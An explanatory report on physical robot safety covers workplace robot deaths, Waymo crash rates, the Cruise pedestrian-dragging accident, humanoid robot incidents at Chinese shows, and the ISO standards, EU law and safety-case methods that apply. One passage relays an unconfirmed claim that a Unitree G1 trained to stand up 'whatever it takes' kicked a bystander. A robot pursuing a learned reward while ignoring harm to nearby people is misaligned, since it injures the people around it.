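*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years, 34 involving stationary robots and seven involving mobile ones. Layne searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. In 32 cases, the robot hit or crushed the victim while moving under its own power.

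At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance of the robot. The descriptions specify the type of maintenance in 17 cases, and in 12 of these the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The true numbers may be higher because many older descriptions were short.

Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, describe a well-known early case in which a robot killed an experienced die-cast operator. He had 15 years in the trade, and many considered him among the best at working with the plant's two robots. In July 1984, one of the robots pinned him against a safety pole. Layne, evidently describing the same accident, adds that he had entered the cell without shutting off the power. To prevent such accidents, Layne recommends the usual measures of guarding the cell and locking off the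 power before anyone enters for non-routine work.

Injuries are much more common than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) used severe-injury reports to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. In those reports, stationary robots mainly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) counted insurance claims, most for minor injuries.

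| Study | Period | What it counts | Total | Stationary | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 1992–2017 | US deaths at work | 41 | 34 | 7 |
| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | 2015–2022 | US accidents with severe injuries | 77 | 54 | 23 |
| Suresh and colleagues | 2001–2020 | Ohio compensation claims | 1,076 | 937 | 64 |

Mobile robots account for 6% to 30% of cases across the studies. The studies count different kinds of harm over different periods, so these figures don't show a trend. The mobile robots are also workplace machines. Layne describes one death in which a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it.

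An injury can be classed as "robot-related" even when the robot was barely involved. About a fifth of the Ohio claims were for overexertion, which includes lifting robot parts, and in 202 claims the robot had no power. Definitions also affect the count of deaths. *Robot safety works both ways*, in Business Insurance, reports an earlier count of 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015 from NIOSH, the US occupational safety research institute where Layne works. Layne found 20 fewer deaths over a longer period, although he believes his search missed some.

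Yearly claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped, which is plausible, but a fall in the number of people working near robots would have the same effect. Deaths in Layne's study stayed roughly level while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot may therefore have fallen, but the installation figures are not specific to the United States.

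*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. Manufacturers had 89% of the industrial robots, so they had roughly three times as many accidents per robot as other businesses. This may be partly because their robots ran for longer or were more powerful.

### Robotaxi crash rates

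*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) reports the newest independent crash rates for robotaxis, based on crashes from 2021 to 2024 in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, whereas human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore had to make the two sets of crashes comparable.

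They removed duplicate reports and cases where the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash occurred. Of the remaining 736 crashes, they kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of the crashes they kept, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in the period, with about 1.3 such crashes per million miles. This was 68% below the human rate in the same places, which implies a human rate of about four per million miles. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes. The result depends on the researchers' judgement of what people would report, but only a large error would reverse it. If they had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they kept, Waymo's rate would still be about a third below the human rate.

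In Phoenix, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers', but in San Francisco it was only 35% lower. In Austin it was 4% higher, although the sample there was small.

Waymo's own newer figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The human figure excludes freeways, is weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives most, and is raised to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Without that increase, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%.

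Other comparisons of Waymo with human drivers give similar results:

- In a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), the reduction was 85% for serious injuries and 92% for pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.
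- *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of new cars with modern driver assistance.

The studies partly cover the same miles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples would be. The insurance study is still a useful check because it doesn't rely on crash reports from Waymo.

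Waymo's total mileage is now close to the 275 million miles without a death that the 3/n rule requires. But Waymo's page combines deaths and serious injuries in one count, and the miles were driven over several years of development, not with a single version of the software.

Robotaxi companies other than Waymo do not disclose their driverless mileage, so researchers have to estimate it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates total robotaxi mileage by dividing Waymo's miles by its estimated market share, the average of two figures, 49% and 68%. On this basis, reported incidents involving injury or property damage fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Some of the fall may be due to a 2025 change in US rules, which no longer require companies to report many minor incidents.

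There is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the areas where the cars operate. This result is important because streets are unstructured environments. It may not apply to household robots, however, because they have to handle objects, while a robotaxi has to avoid contact. The crash rates also describe the whole car, so they do not show whether its learned parts make it safer or more dangerous.

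### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from their reports.

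Before the accident, the Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the lane next to the kerb, beside a Nissan with a human driver. The times below are in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | Both cars have set off on green. The pedestrian enters the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the signal. The Cruise car is moving at 5.5 mph. |
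| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and continues into the Nissan's. The Cruise car has reached 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking first. |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car stops tracking her continuously. |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. The car is moving at 18.4 mph. |
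| −0.25 | The car sends commands to steer and brake. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and wrongly registers a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath. |
| 5.8 | The car detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest. |

The car accelerated the whole time the pedestrian was in its lane because a machine-learned component predicted that she would be gone when the car arrived. She did leave the lane in time. The car's predictions for her and the Nissan were then consistent with a collision between them, but its software did not account for that possibility.

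After the Nissan threw her into the Cruise car's lane, the Cruise car took about half a second to send the braking command. Exponent concluded that the car would have avoided her entirely if it had reacted at once. This is physically plausible, because an ordinary car braking hard on a dry road can achieve the deceleration required. The Cruise car was travelling at about 8.2 m/s and had 6.6 m to stop, so it needed to decelerate at about $8.2^2/(2\times6.6)\approx5.1$ m/s², before any allowance for delay in the brakes.

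The manoeuvre after the collision caused further harm. The car was designed to pull over after some collisions to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) explains that the car pulled over because it had classified the impact as a side collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car also misidentified its own position and did not detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

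The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Its left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software didn't identify them as part of a person. The car stopped early only because her body caused a wheel to slip, and it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, too soon for anyone to intervene.

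Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the accident resembles the hazards that ISO 21448 addresses. Staying put would have been much safer here than looking for a better place to stop, although stopping is not always safe. Fox Business reports that Exponent found a human driver would have done better. An alert driver would have noticed the impact and checked before moving.

Cruise and General Motors had an interest in the investigators' findings. Smith (2024) points out that both companies were Quinn Emanuel's clients and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. The companies' interest is less of a concern for the timeline, much of which is unfavourable to Cruise. Summaries of the findings can still be misleading. Axios reported that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian, but Koopman's timeline shows that tracking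 became intermittent in the last two seconds, when it mattered most.

### Humanoid robots at public shows

In June 2026, a video spread online of a humanoid robot kicking a small boy in the stomach. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* quotes the newspaper Shanghai Daily, which placed the incident at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang. The boy was not seriously hurt, but his mother complained that the staff were slow to react. The robot was a G1 from the Chinese company Unitree, which weighs about 32 kg according to the Greek newspaper Τα Νέα's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026).

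*The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), an Asia Business Daily story that relies on the Yonhap news agency, adds that the boy leaned in close while the robot was performing a spinning kick. Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 newtons, the weight of a 10 kg object at rest. This figure gives little idea of the impact, which also depends on how fast the foot was moving.

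It is unclear who or what was controlling the robot. Lim describes such shows as programmed routines. Τα Νέα remarks that powerful robots are unsuitable for parties even under remote control, which suggests, but does not establish, that this one had an operator. NDTV quotes a social media user who assumes that the robot was autonomous. None of the three sources quotes Unitree or the organizer on this point. There is therefore no good evidence that learning caused the kick, although even a programmed routine may rely on a learned controller to keep the robot balanced.

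Another G1 had injured a man earlier in 2026. Τα Νέα reports that the robot lost its balance in front of an audience and hit him in the face with its limbs as it fell, making him bleed. The article also includes a social media post from 18 February that says the robot instead kicked the man in the nose while trying to get up. According to the post, developers had used reinforcement learning to train the robot to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall.

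If the post is right, the robot learned to stand up without learning to avoid people nearby, which makes this a real example of a reward that omits side effects. But the post is by an outsider and gives no evidence about the software, and a robot can also hit somebody just by falling over.

Lim and NDTV report three similar incidents. Lim mentions a G1 that injured a child with its arm while dancing at a festival in Shanxi in March, and a robot at a "Robot Olympics" that left its track and ran into a spectator. NDTV describes a robot that tripped at a school sports day in Xinjiang in May and then made kicking movements while the performers around it stepped back. NDTV says the number of people had confused the robot, but gives no source.

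A barrier like the fence around a factory cell could have prevented most of these injuries. Requiring one would be reasonable for a stage show, but it would be of little use for a robot that has to help somebody out of bed.

### The cases by hazard class

The table assigns each case to one of Ertle's five classes. "Human-caused" means that a person triggered the accident, whether or not that person was to blame.

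| Case | Hazard class | Did learning contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Die-cast operator, 1984 | Robot-originated and human-caused | No |
| Worker and laser-guided forklift | Robot-originated and human-caused | Probably not |
| Cruise car hits the pedestrian | Robot-originated and human-caused, by the Nissan's driver | Unknown, though a learned component predicted her path |
| Cruise car drags her | Robot-originated and robot-initiated | Unknown |
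| G1 kicks a boy | Robot-originated and human-caused, if he moved into the kick | Unknown |
| G1 hits a man in the face | Robot-originated and robot-initiated | Unknown, with one unconfirmed claim that it did |
| G1 hits a child while dancing | Robot-originated, trigger unclear | Unknown |
| Robot leaves its track | Robot-originated and robot-initiated | Unknown |
| Robot trips at a school | Robot-originated and robot-initiated | Unknown |

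The robot itself was the source of the harmful energy in every case. None resembles a robot leaving a plastic bowl on a hot stove. This may be because few robots handle household objects without supervision, or because records don't identify such accidents. If a robot started a kitchen fire, the fire service might record only a burnt bowl on a stove, and a search for the word "robot" would miss it.

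### What the records leave out

Most of the records don't include exposure, the number of hours, miles or performances during which an accident could have happened. Suppose humanoids injured five people at shows in a year. That would be one injury per 200 shows if there were 1,000 shows, but one per 20,000 if there were 100,000. Nobody has published the number of shows, so a count of injuries isn't enough to tell how dangerous the shows are.

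No single reporting requirement covers all these robots. An American robotaxi company has to report its crashes, but a show organizer in another country may not have to report accidents. Even workplace records are hard to search. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, a CDC page, notes that there are no standard codes for robot injuries and that injury data systems lack detail on how the accidents happened.

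A legal duty does not guarantee a complete report either. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on the day after the accident. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging because they intended to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise never told the media about the dragging.

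Which humanoid incidents get reported depends on what people film and share. A robot that kicks a child in front of a crowd will appear in newspapers around the world, particularly if it is wearing a costume, while an owner bruised by a robot at home may tell only the manufacturer. All the humanoid incidents described above happened at public events, but this selection would lead us to expect that even if private homes were more dangerous.

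Software causes are the hardest to establish. The details of the Cruise accident became public only after California had suspended the company's permit and investigators had examined its data, and Exponent's published report is still partly redacted. There is no comparable investigation of the humanoid incidents. To determine whether learning contributed, an investigator would need to know which software was running, whether a person was controlling the robot, and what the robot was trying to do. In the case of the man with the bleeding nose, a few seconds of the robot's control log might show whether it was falling over or trying to stand up.

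## What standards, law and safety cases require

Companies will sell household robots before anybody has useful accident records for them, so standards committees and legislators have to decide what a maker must show before selling one. Their documents are good evidence of what experts and governments currently accept as proof of safety, but a robot can comply with a standard and still be dangerous in a way the standard doesn't cover.

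### The standards for robots

ISO publishes general standards, such as ISO 12100, and type-C standards, each covering one kind of machine. Where a type-C standard differs from a general one, the type-C standard takes precedence.

The type-C standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose third edition appeared in February 2025. Its introduction limits the standard to workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults (ISO, 2025). The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements and sorts robots into two classes for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. It also incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, the specification that contains the separation distance formula.

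The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report. Vision-language-action models did not exist when it began, and no heading in the contents of Part 1 concerns learning. The standard's limits on speed, force and stopping distance are still useful for an arm with a learned controller, since they work the same way whatever produces the movement, but they do not improve the controller's decisions.

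ISO 10218 also divides the work of making a robot safe between its manufacturer and an integrator. Part 1 treats the robot as partly completed machinery. Part 2 is for the integrator, the company that builds the arm into a cell and knows what it will lift and who will be nearby. ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work beside an arm depends on the whole application. The maker of a household robot sells it as a finished product, with no integrator and nobody with safety training to inspect each kitchen.

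ISO 13482 is the standard that most closely fits household robots. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots. A second edition, for service robots in personal and commercial use, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. ISO emphasizes physical contact between robots and people in its summary of the draft. *Robotics*, a page from the German standards institute DIN, explains that the standard responds to the hazards of new kinds of robot in non-industrial environments.

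These standards left a gap for humanoids in factories. BSI, the British standards body, points out that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility and ISO 13482 does not address industry. ISO 25785-1, which was a committee draft in June 2026, would fill this gap for robots that need active control to stay upright and could fall over if they lose power. According to ISO's summary, it covers only workplaces that exclude the public or limit its access, so it would not apply to humanoids performing for a crowd.

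| Document | Status | Environment | Handled objects | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Third edition, 2025 | Workplaces without the public | Integrator assesses them for each cell | No heading in Part 1 |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition; successor in final approval in June 2026 | Homes and businesses, but not industry or medicine | Little on dangerous combinations | "Incorrect autonomous decisions" in the 2014 edition |
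| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | Industrial workplaces, including uneven ground | Excludes dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal | Not mentioned in the scope |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, 2024 | Any | Not its subject | Its main subject |

ISO has also begun drafting a standard for requirements common to industrial and service robots. In the working draft's summary, ISO notes that people of any age or ability may use service robots. Designing for such a wide range of users is much harder than designing for trained adults.

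### AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives guidance on using AI in or near safety functions. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements that a manufacturer could claim to meet. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I technology with existing functional safety standards, but they need additional methods for Class II, and no known set of methods is sufficient for Class III.

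The report separately grades how a system uses AI. A network that detects a person and stops the arm is part of a safety function. A network that only chooses the next dish is not, but it can still affect safety, for example if it repeatedly steers the arm towards people and the stop function has to act more often. The lowest grade applies only if engineers have separated the AI so that it cannot affect the safety function.

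This grading works well when a robot has a clear safety function. But the network that selects a stove top as the place to put a plastic bowl causes the hazard directly, and the robot may have no separate function to catch the mistake. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have been developing a successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, to turn the guidance into requirements.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

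Standards are usually voluntary, but the European Union sets basic safety requirements for machines in law. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It protects people and, where appropriate, domestic animals, property and the environment, so it covers more kinds of harm than ISO 12100.

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessor. Four are familiar hardware, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated fixing tools. The fifth is safety components that use machine learning for a safety function and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving". The sixth is machinery with such systems built in, although the assessor examines only those systems.

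The behaviour must therefore be self-evolving and must ensure a safety function, meaning that it serves to remove or reduce a risk. A learned person detector that stops the arm ensures a safety function. A learned planner that decides where to put the dishes does not, so no outside assessor has to examine its decisions, even though one could start a kitchen fire. The maker itself must still assess that risk.

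A maker that uses learning in a safety function may have to pay for an outside assessment. This gives makers a reason to keep learning out of safety functions, which usually makes those functions easier to verify. It could also discourage a useful precaution, such as a learned detector for hot stoves, because a competitor that relies on a warning in the manual doesn't have to pay for an assessment.

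The first condition is harder to interpret because "self-evolving behaviour" is not among the 38 terms defined in Article 3 of the consolidated text of May 2026. On a narrow reading, it means learning during use, so a person detector that does not learn after sale would not count. A blog post by Cristal Standards (2025) argues for a broad reading under which most machine-learned components count, because their behaviour evolved during training and is hard to predict afterwards.

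The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better. Under the safety requirements in Annex III, makers must assess hazards from the machine's "intended evolution" after sale, which also supports this reading. The broad reading fits the purpose of outside assessment, because Article 6 lists missing standards and uncertain risk assessment methods as grounds for requiring it, and both apply to frozen networks. A cautious maker would therefore arrange an outside assessment for any learned safety function until the Commission or a court settles the question.

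Annex III adds that control systems with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. They must also allow recording of data on safety-related decisions, which the maker has to keep for a year. People must always be able to correct the machine. The records would help investigate accidents like the humanoid ones, where nobody published what the software was doing. The limit on movement space is less useful in a kitchen, because the stove is inside the space where the robot has to work.

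The rules on later changes have a similar gap. A "substantial modification" is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. If an outsider retrains a robot and it begins to leave bowls on the stove, the change creates a hazard, but neither a guard nor a stronger frame would fix it, so it may not meet the definition. The manufacturer's planned updates also fall outside the definition, so the original risk assessment must cover them.

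This regulation may not apply to a household robot. Article 2 excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them. A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly a household appliance, but a humanoid that also helps an old man out of bed is a less clear case. If the exclusion applies and the robot has a wireless connection, radio equipment law generally lets the maker assess its safety without an outside body.

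### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, data quality, record keeping and human oversight. In its original form, the act would have applied these requirements directly to AI safety components in machinery that needs outside assessment. Makers would have had to comply with two overlapping sets of rules.

An amending law changed this in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amends both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. According to Cooley, another law firm, the new regulation moves machinery to a different section of the AI Act's annex, so most of the Act's high-risk duties no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead add the relevant health and safety requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation.

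For AI that remains directly under the EU AI Act, the new compliance dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes another mechanism that lets the Commission limit the act's duties where product law already imposes equivalent ones.

Some of the rules that robot makers will have to meet are not yet available. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that until harmonised standards appear, makers have to assess risks using current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology. The EU recognizes harmonised standards as a way to show compliance, so a maker that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

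### The United States and China

American standards bodies have adopted ISO 10218 as a national standard, but no federal safety regulation is specific to industrial robots. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognized serious hazards. For household robots, the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers to report defects that could create a substantial hazard, but it generally doesn't require approval before sale. American law therefore relies more on action after a robot is sold, which works only if someone recognizes that the robot caused the damage.

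A draft plan from China's industry ministry, MIIT, calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). For industry, the draft covers structured and semi-structured environments. It also proposes a unique identifier for each robot.

In December 2026, MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) opened nine proposed mandatory standards to comment for a week. The notice concerns permission to start the projects, so makers have no finished requirements to follow yet. Xinhua names electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design among the subjects. The ethics standard would make robots identify themselves as robots, require the user's confirmation before intimate contact and forbid designs that encourage emotional dependence. These rules address psychological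 harm, which most machine standards leave out, but not physical hazards such as a robot putting a bowl on a stove.

### SACE and AMLAS

A manufacturer can meet every applicable standard and still have no explanation of why its robot is safe in a kitchen. A safety case is meant to provide that explanation through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Researchers at the University of York have written two guides to building safety cases. SACE (Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) covers a whole autonomous system in a complex environment, and AMLAS (Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) covers one machine-learned component within such a system.

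SACE has eight stages:

1. Define the operating context, meaning what the robot does by itself, where, and in which situations.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios by considering how the robot's decisions could cause harm in that context.
3. Write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the robot has to behave in those scenarios.
4. Turn the concept into safety requirements for the parts of the system.
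5. Show that the design meets the requirements.
6. Look for failures that the design could introduce, and deal with them.
7. Show that the robot stays safe when it leaves its operating context.
8. Verify that the finished system meets its safety requirements.

The seventh stage differs most from the analysis of a factory cell, where the assessor can assume that conditions in the cell will stay the same. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone for inspecting mines. The drone cannot use GPS underground and may lose its signal there, so engineers had to show that it could retrace its path and land safely without help.

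AMLAS takes over when SACE assigns a safety requirement to a learned component. For example, a table-clearing robot might need a network that recognizes sharp knives so that the robot leaves them alone. AMLAS would then have six stages:

1. Scope the assurance by working out what the network contributes to safety. Here, a missed knife could lead to a cut.
2. Write requirements for its performance and robustness, such as finding 99.9% of knives within a metre, even in dim light or half under a napkin.
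3. Specify and check the data. They have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and the developers keep separate sets for training, internal testing and final verification.
4. Train the model, and record why the developers chose its design and settings.
5. Verify the model with data that its developers did not use, preferably under independent testers.
6. Install it in the robot, test the two together and monitor for conditions that the data did not cover.

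Every stage of both guides ends with a piece of the argument and the evidence for it, so a reviewer can trace the claim about knives back to particular images. But AMLAS starts from existing requirements, so it cannot reveal that the stove matters. People still have to think of that scenario in the second stage of SACE. AMLAS also suits supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, better than learning by trial and error, and developers would have to repeat much of the process for a robot that keeps learning after delivery.

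### A safety case for clearing a kitchen table

A safety case for a simple household robot that moves dishes from a table to a tray on the counter might specify that the owner marks the positions of the tray and the stove at installation. A conventional program then prevents the gripper from opening near the stove.

| Part | Content | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The robot puts a dish on or beside the stove at most once in a million clearings | Accidents or near misses at a higher rate |
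| Operating limits | Empty crockery, cutlery without sharp knives, and a tray at least a metre from the stove | Owners routinely put the tray elsewhere |
| Hazard list | Results of environmental hazard analysis and a matrix of object pairs | An accident of a type not on the list |
| Evidence | Tests of the learned planner, the gripper check and the whole robot in varied kitchens | Real kitchens differ from the test kitchens |
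| Outside the limits | The robot leaves unsuitable objects alone, or returns them to the table | An object that is dangerous on the table |
| Monitoring | The robot reports every release that the check blocks | Dangerous releases that the check does not notice |
| Updates | The maker repeats the tests before each release | A change that reaches homes without the tests |

A complete case would need similar claims about cuts, collisions and falls. Under the 3/n rule, the maker would need three million clearings without a failure to support the stove claim alone if it tested the robot as a whole. Testing the planner and the check separately takes far fewer trials. If the planner never chooses the stove in 3,000 test clearings, and the check blocks all of 3,000 deliberate attempts to release a dish there, the 95% upper bound on each failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two bounds gives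 1 in a million.

This multiplication is valid only if the two parts fail independently. They might not, because both rely on the robot's estimate of its own position. If that estimate is a metre off, the planner may treat the stove as the counter, while the check looks up the wrong place on its map and permits the release. The bound would then be no better than 1 in 1,000. For 1,000 robots that each clear three tables a day, that would raise the bound from about one dangerous release a year to three a day. The maker should therefore also run the tests with wrong position estimates, or give the check its own heat sensor.

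Tests on the physical robot are necessary even if a simulation goes well. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for removing space debris, with 20 requirements that engineers checked in simulation and on hardware. Some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into hardware limits. The engineers also deliberately introduced faults and confirmed that monitoring software detected them. A kitchen robot's maker could run the same test by moving the stove marker or covering a camera.

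Monitoring then tests the argument in real homes. If the planner's bound is right, 3,000 clearings a day should average at most about three blocked releases. If an update raises this to 30, something is wrong with the planner, even though no dish has reached a stove. The maker should stop the update and investigate before the check has to block thousands of releases.

How much of the safety case the maker has to redo depends on the change. If the maker retrains the planner, it needs new tests of both the planner and the whole robot. If it adds a task, such as loading the dishwasher, it has to review the operating limits and the hazard list, because the robot will now handle wet knives. If the robot learns at home, the maker can let it remember where the tray usually stands but prevent it from changing the gripper check.

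Owners may also want to teach the robot new behaviour. Farrell and colleagues summarize a project in which users of a household assistant, Care-O-bot, could build new behaviours from existing ones, and researchers provided automated checks for the results. The researchers could check the robot's decisions exhaustively because it followed explicit rules. A robot whose neural network learns from the owner's demonstrations would be much harder to check this way.

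### Whether a persuasive case is a true one

A safety case can convince a regulator even if the system is dangerous. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. A maker of household robots also has a financial interest in concluding that its robots are safe.

In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. A careful analysis would probably have revealed the danger of fuel near a hot pipe.

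The usual reply is that a written argument at least exposes its assumptions to criticism. Somebody who reads that the tray stands a metre from the stove can visit 50 homes and measure. Without a safety case, an engineer might make the same assumption and never write it down. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases kept, but shortened, made easier to understand and renamed "risk cases", so that their writers would look for danger.

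The reply is convincing only if an independent reviewer has the time, access and incentive to look for mistakes. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. The hazard list is especially hard to review because reviewers can check the listed hazards more easily than they can notice a missing one. The University of York's *Identifying hazards* acknowledges that the result varies with the analyst's experience, the available time and the people consulted. Farrell and colleagues also consider the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved. A safety case for a household robot is therefore most credible when it makes predictions that could prove wrong, such as the number of blocked releases, and the maker publishes the results.

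### A fixed cell and a learning robot compared

| | Fixed robot cell | Learning robot in a home |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | The fence or sensor field, with known equipment and trained staff inside | The home, with whatever objects and people are in it |
| Hazard list | Nearly complete for the specified task, and reviewed when the task changes | Incomplete at sale, with general rules for unlisted objects and additions from use |
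| Source of behaviour | A program that engineers wrote and can read | Training data or experience, usually alongside conventional software |
| Safe state | A stop, at any point of the arm's path | Depends on the situation, since a stop may block an exit or leave a bowl on a stove |
| Evidence | Measured stopping distances, validated reaction times and tests of each protective device | Statistical tests in varied homes, verification of learned components and monitoring after sale |
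| Treatment of change | The owner reopens the assessment before changing the cell | The maker repeats tests after each update, and limits or rechecks what the robot learns at home |
| Who completes the assessment | The integrator, who knows the finished cell | The maker before sale, with an outside assessor for some learned safety functions, and then the robot itself in each kitchen |
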